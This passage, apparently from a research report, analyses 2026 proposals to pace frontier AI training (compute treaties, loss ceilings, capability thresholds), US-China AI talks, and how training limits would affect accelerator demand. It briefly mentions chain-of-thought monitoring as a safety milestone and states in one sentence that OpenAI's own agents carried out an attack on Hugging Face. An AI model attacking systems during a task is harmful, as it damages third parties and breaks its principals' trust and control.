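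| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Developers, with outside evaluators, later governments | Evaluators' confirmation that safeguards are in place |
| Amodei, November | Models above certain capability thresholds | Government agencies or testers they license | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss, alongside other measures | The developers themselves | A concrete advance in monitoring AI behaviour |

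Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's duties begin. About 290 H100e would reach that ceiling in 100 days. The treaty would have allowed GPT-3, but DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the permitted compute and GPT-4 twenty times.

The ceiling alone would not freeze capabilities. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a developer could reproduce GPT-4's performance with 10^24 FLOP within three years of its release. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, though such restrictions are much harder to define than a compute limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

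The employees want much less for now, in effect only the means to set a limit later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request for government support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a developer could use any amount of compute as long as the resulting AI stayed below that level. The group used to put international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks that starting at home may be better.

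Amodei's September plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as test the results. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said pacing does not mean halting training. He also warned some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

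Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. A second Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), presented their agreement as a joint call for a slowdown, although neither man had specified a pace.

The second essay is more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) lists its principles for legislation:

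- Developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The only number in the proposal is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Amodei fears that AI systems will increasingly design better AI systems, and the wait is meant to keep people involved. Even if each new model took no time to build, the wait would limit developers to four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, but it would not limit the size of each round.

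In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these principles but doubts that tests and risk reports would have consequences. He worries that a company that only wants to meet the letter of the law could easily write an acceptable report. He also complains that Anthropic prefers limits based on capability but has not named a measure. The lack of a measure is the largest gap in Amodei's plan, because nobody can say whether a given model would be above his thresholds.

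### A ceiling on loss

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit and the next milestone.

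He doesn't say where the first limit should be, but he expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and wants developers to have shared norms for testing such models before anyone uses them. Developers may have little time to agree on these norms. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, a developer would get from a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

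Unlike a compute ceiling, a limit based on loss also accounts for better algorithms and data. Pachocki thinks AI systems could rapidly improve pretraining as early as 2027, which would make models better without more chips. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus makes a similar point and considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

The measure has two serious weaknesses, which Pachocki mostly concedes. It leaves out post-training, so a loss limit set in 2023 would have affected little of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025 except GPT-4.5. Developers also use different tokenizers and test data, so a loss of 0.70 at one company isn't equivalent to 0.70 at another. Pachocki believes developers can find comparable measures if they agree to be transparent. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's progress relative to its own earlier models, which avoids comparing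 companies but doesn't produce a common limit.

It is also hard to say how dangerous a model with a given loss would be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart, and Pachocki himself does not know which will appear at a loss of 0.70. A limit at that loss would be a precaution, and it could turn out to be much too strict or too late.

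On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the general idea in a post. They want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each further step. The first threshold would concern monitoring, and the limits could move as safeguards and human abilities improve. Punto Informatico notes that the post mentions neither laws nor government intervention. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model, whereas OpenAI's limits would depend on developers honouring their agreement.

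Any of these limits would also require some way for developers and governments to verify that others were complying.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. But he estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months. If only American developers slowed down, a delay of one to two years could use up their lead. He therefore combines pacing with tighter export controls and measures against distillation. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

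The measured lag may make this danger look greater than it is. Chinese developers are short of chips and have caught up partly by copying American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy and would need more chips and ideas of their own to take the lead. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. This makes the risk of a moderate American slowdown look acceptable, but nobody has tested how Chinese developers would do without a leader to follow.

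Trump puts far more weight on winning. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November, using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He is open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include a treaty like Scher and colleagues'.

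Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A more capable defender is useful, but he is wrong about where attacks come from, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a developer can hold back a model without an agreement, but not that every developer will, especially when a rival is about to release something better. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried two months later. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they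 are.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The six-week delay in November shows that Anthropic will still accept a limited disadvantage by holding back alone, but it is no longer committed to accepting a large one.

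OpenAI draws a different conclusion from the same problem. It cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing customers to less careful rivals. Competition is therefore a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, but it supports a limit that binds all leading developers. Fear of China is similarly an argument against a limit that binds only American companies. Neither is an objection to an agreement that includes both countries.

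The remaining objection to slowing down is that it delays the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Amodei takes this seriously. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and promises to stop if he changes his mind. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined. His answer would show whether fear of China is what keeps him from supporting a pause.

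Some members of Congress consider pacing far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Representative Ro Khanna wants a ban on AI that improves itself, along with criminal liability for developers (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Either ban would require Congress to define superintelligence or self-improvement precisely enough for a court to apply, which is difficult when AI already helps write much of the code at AI companies.

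A pause of fixed length also achieves less when development is faster. According to ABC News, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, then estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety research has not sped up as much, developers would need longer pauses to keep the same safety margin.

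### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They planned the next exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing's keeps the term AI.

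The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Officials were still contacting each other directly, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That week the US and nine partner countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups.

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Neither government included this in a written statement. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both sides wanted moderate safety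 rules, but did not say what the rules would be.

None of these announcements limits the training of AI models. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides would also discuss how to share methods of testing advanced AI. Any agreement based on capability would require common tests, so this part of the talks is closest to the proposals of Amodei and Pachocki. But even with a shared test, the two governments would still have to decide what result should stop a training run.

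## What a limit on training would do to demand for accelerators

A limit that applies only to final training runs affects a small part of the demand for chips, because developers use most of their chips for other work. A developer that stops a training run also keeps the chips it was using. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6% of the R&D spending to the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data.

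### What developers use their chips for

The estimate for OpenAI rests on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. Two Chinese developers divide their spending similarly, though each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The shares would be higher if measured in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. But a company has to rent its idle chips too, so spending is the better guide to how many chips it needs.

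Inference has since caught up with R&D at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company divided its 2025 compute about equally between the two. Its total spending on compute rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so spending on R&D grew about 1.6-fold and spending on inference about 4.5-fold. At Anthropic, research and training still accounted for most of the spending.

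If final runs remained a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending, they took about 5% of its compute in 2025, far less than the third of AI electricity that Epoch roughly attributes to training. The share may have grown in 2026. If OpenAI's stock of chips quadruples again this year, it will average about 3.7 million H100e. The run implied for September by the 5-times trend would take 12% of this year's chip time, and the run Nesov guessed at would take less than 3%.

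The five developers with the most computing power had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, perhaps 40% of the chips in operation. If they all divide their compute as OpenAI does, stopping every final training run would free about 2% of the world's AI chips. Some limits cover more than final training runs. OpenAI's September pause also included testing, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict research.

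### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year, stops growing during a pause of p years, and then resumes at its old rate. On any later date,

> compute with the pause / compute without it = 5^−p

By the chip-count identity, the number of H100e needed for a run of fixed length falls by the same proportion. The last column shows the result for a run that would otherwise need 1.6 million H100e, the trend value for September 2026.

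| Length of pause | Reduction in later runs | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6% | 1.5 million |
| Six weeks | 17% | 1.3 million |
| Three months | 33% | 1.1 million |
| One year | 80% | 320,000 |

Training compute may have grown more slowly than 5 times a year recently. If no model has used more compute than Grok 4, the rate since GPT-4 has been 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a one-year pause would make later training runs 60% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

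The table probably overstates the effect of short pauses, because chips keep arriving while training is on hold. OpenAI's stock of chips has recently grown by about 5% every two weeks, so the company could start the postponed run on more chips and soon return to trend. It would stay behind trend only if it also stopped adding chips, or if it needed the lessons of one run to plan the next.

A short pause also has little effect on chip purchases. Stopping 5% of a developer's chips for two weeks wastes about 0.2% of its chip time for the year, even if those chips sit idle. Edelman and Ho put the lead time for buying chips at half a year, so OpenAI's August pause ended long before a changed order could have affected deliveries. A year-long pause would give companies time to postpone orders.

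### Ceilings on compute and on loss

Under a fixed compute ceiling, training runs would stop growing while chips kept getting faster. If chip speed grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, the largest permitted run needs 29% fewer physical chips every year. With a ceiling at Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, that run would take about 64,000 B200s for 100 days. Two years later, 32,000 of the newest chips would be enough. Measured in H100e, the requirement would stay at 140,000, while the trend of fivefold annual growth would have raised it 25-fold over the same two years.

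A ceiling on loss reduces the number of chips needed faster than a ceiling on compute does, because better algorithms also cut the compute needed to reach a given loss. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips per run falls by a factor of 4.2 each year.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. Nesov's long-run figure is a factor of 1.5 a year. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments imply about 1.9 if the gains from better data and better recipes multiply, though Patel and Han measured benchmark scores instead of loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The table starts from a run on 100,000 chips.

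| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | Yearly fall in chips per run | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Nesov | 2.1-fold | 11,000 |
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han | 2.7-fold | 5,300 |
| 2.8 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.9-fold | 1,700 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI | 4.2-fold | 1,350 |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 4.9-fold | 850 |

Which estimate is right hardly matters for total demand, since even 11,000 chips are a very small share of a world stock of tens of millions. It matters much more to an inspector trying to find forbidden runs by looking for large clusters.

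A loss ceiling also leaves developers free to use more compute than they need. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, a model with half the optimal number of parameters can reach the same loss if trained on about 2.5 times as many tokens. That takes 26% more training compute but roughly halves the compute for every token the model later produces. A quarter-size model would take about 4.5 times the training compute. A company with hundreds of millions of users might well choose that. The number of chips per run would then rise once, but it would still fall every year afterwards.

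### What would absorb the freed chips

OpenAI chose to make a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks the company probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, and its stock of chips kept growing. This is one case, and OpenAI was free to make a larger run later, but it suggests that a developer short of chips quickly finds other uses for those its final run doesn't need.

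Inference could use far more accelerators than a limit on final training runs would free up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year. Over the same year, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work. This improvement alone means that a given amount of work needs fewer chips, so demand for chips keeps growing only if demand for agentic work grows faster than the amount each chip can do.

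In the first half of 2026, demand for computing power apparently exceeded supply, so a few per cent more capacity from cancelled training runs would have been used at once. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free computing power for its main services, and that users of Anthropic's coding tool reached their usage limits sooner than expected. In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power soon if trends continued, above all for agents.

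Within R&D, the type of limit determines where the chips go:

- Under a compute ceiling, developers can improve their models only through better algorithms and data, so experiments become more valuable.
- Under a ceiling on pretraining loss, more efficient pretraining saves money but can't produce a lower loss. Post-training is outside the limit and could take much more compute.
- Under either ceiling, a developer can train more models. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, though the thirtieth model would probably add little.

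Researchers also use more inference themselves. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't last long, but a limit on final training runs wouldn't reduce this demand.

Even a much broader limit might only slow the growth in demand. Suppose OpenAI split its compute equally between R&D and inference in 2025, then froze all its R&D compute at that level while inference grew fourfold a year. Its total compute would grow 2.5-fold in the first year and 3.4-fold in the second, instead of fourfold in both.

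The weak point in this calculation is the assumed growth of inference. Customers buy more inference partly because each new model can do more, so a ceiling on capability would eventually slow that growth too. If inference grew only 1.5 times a year while R&D stayed frozen, OpenAI's total would grow just 1.25-fold in the first year. Chipmakers are on course to sell 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so they would have far too many chips if every large buyer slowed to that rate. The possibility that inference demand stops growing is a much bigger risk to chipmakers than the chips released from training runs.

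### Spending, shipments and prices around the pauses

Before August 2026, the large cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year and had announced similar growth for 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Broadband Breakfast reported in April that the price of computing time on Nvidia chips had risen by 48% in recent months. In May, Epoch put the increase at about 30% for the year so far. The two figures may cover different periods or chips, but both show prices rising while supply was growing fast.

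The figures published since the first pause show no fall in demand. In September, Epoch AI still put OpenAI's commitment for the year at about $50 billion. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e between the second and third quarters. Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, to rent 110,000 GPUs. Epoch estimates that these are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than double the usual price of about $2 in 2024 and 2025.

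This is weak evidence that the pauses had no effect. Companies had ordered most of the chips shipped in the third quarter before OpenAI announced anything, and the SpaceX contract may also predate the announcement. Given Edelman and Ho's lead times, changes to orders in August would affect shipments from early 2027 and new data centres from later that year. Spending plans for 2027 will be a better test of the pauses' effect than deliveries in 2026.

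Developers might welcome a slowdown for financial reasons. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that they have to pay for successive research cycles and secure enough computing power to serve customers. A coordinated slowdown could reduce some of that spending, although Hsiao finds no public evidence that cost was the motive for the September appeals. The saving would be small if the agreement covered only final training runs.

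### The November fall in AI shares

Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that the stock market had dropped so much in November that Trump intervened to bring back Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) confirms the fall, reporting that the S&P 500 lost 3.7% on 20 November and ended more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Nvidia fell 13.8% that day and Broadcom 12.1%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, reported that some on Wall Street called it panic.

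Reporters gave several reasons. WLRN mentioned doubts about whether the high share prices and heavy spending were justified, and election victories for candidates who want to slow data-centre construction. Huang had resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) added concern about tighter chip export rules. The BIS rule on renting chips to Chinese companies had taken effect the day before.

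NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its shares rose more than 31% that day and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index nearly 7%, according to *Huang's Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade, but questions remain* (2026). Trump said the market's reaction had "probably" played a part in his decision to press for Huang's return, but that he cared more about the long-term benefit to the company. So the newsletter was right about the fall and at least partly right about the intervention.

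The size of the rebound suggests that Nvidia's leadership was a major cause of the fall, though some companies that Nvidia had invested in recovered only part of their losses. The dates give little reason to think the pauses caused the fall. The S&P 500 set its record in October, after OpenAI's August and September pauses and Amodei's first essay, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining only after the rebound.

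Investors also have more reason to fear limits on data centres than limits on training, because a chip without a data centre can't be used for inference either. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why AI's growth could depart from its trend before 2030.

### How much a slowdown would delay capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. They measure those abilities with METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

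Their model consists of two equations:

> Y = F(A × C)

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the training compute, A the efficiency of the algorithms and E the compute used for experiments. In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A approaches λ/β times that of E. Because the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, F must have been a power law over that period, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

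The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI agents reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and they reach 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. The second delay is longer because more of the progress toward 80% reliability happens after compute growth slows.

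That scenario slows training and experiments together. A ceiling on final training runs would freeze only training compute, C. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, and a seven-month doubling time implies that compute grew about 3.3-fold a year. In their model, training compute and algorithms therefore contribute about equally to progress. If experiments kept growing as before, the ceiling would roughly halve the horizon's growth rate, although it would directly affect only about 5% of a developer's chips.

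Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training compute varies but the algorithms stay the same. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and only Llama's horizons came directly from METR's tests, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

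This test doesn't check the second equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute. That equation was chosen because it was plausible and kept the model simple. Developers' budgets support it, since OpenAI would hardly devote nine-tenths of its R&D compute to other work if that work didn't help. But the number of researchers also grew between 2019 and 2025, so the trend alone can't show how much of the progress came from them and how much from compute.

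Evidence from Chinese developers counts against the assumption for individual companies. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 3% and 4% as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did, yet open models trail the best closed ones by only months. These developers evidently get much of their algorithmic progress from others. Total progress could still depend on the leading companies' experiments, in which case a limit on those companies would slow the followers too.

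METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed within a year is harder to reconcile with the model. Under the proportional rule, the growth rate of the company's compute should also have doubled. Anthropic's compute spending grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, so doubling that rate would mean about 7-fold growth. Its compute and infrastructure costs grew 3.8-fold in the year to mid-2026. The comparison is rough, because those costs include serving customers and METR's estimate is not a time-horizon measurement. One explanation is that AI systems now do part of the research, a factor the model deliberately leaves out.

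The proportional rule also fails if compute stops growing. It implies no further progress, but in the second equation a constant budget for experiments still produces new ideas, though more and more slowly. With β set to 1 for illustration, algorithms would improve 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze and 1.6-fold in the second, instead of 3.5-fold in each. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress would slow less. A limit on compute would then delay capabilities less than Whitfill and colleagues predict, and under a loss ceiling the number of chips per run would fall faster.
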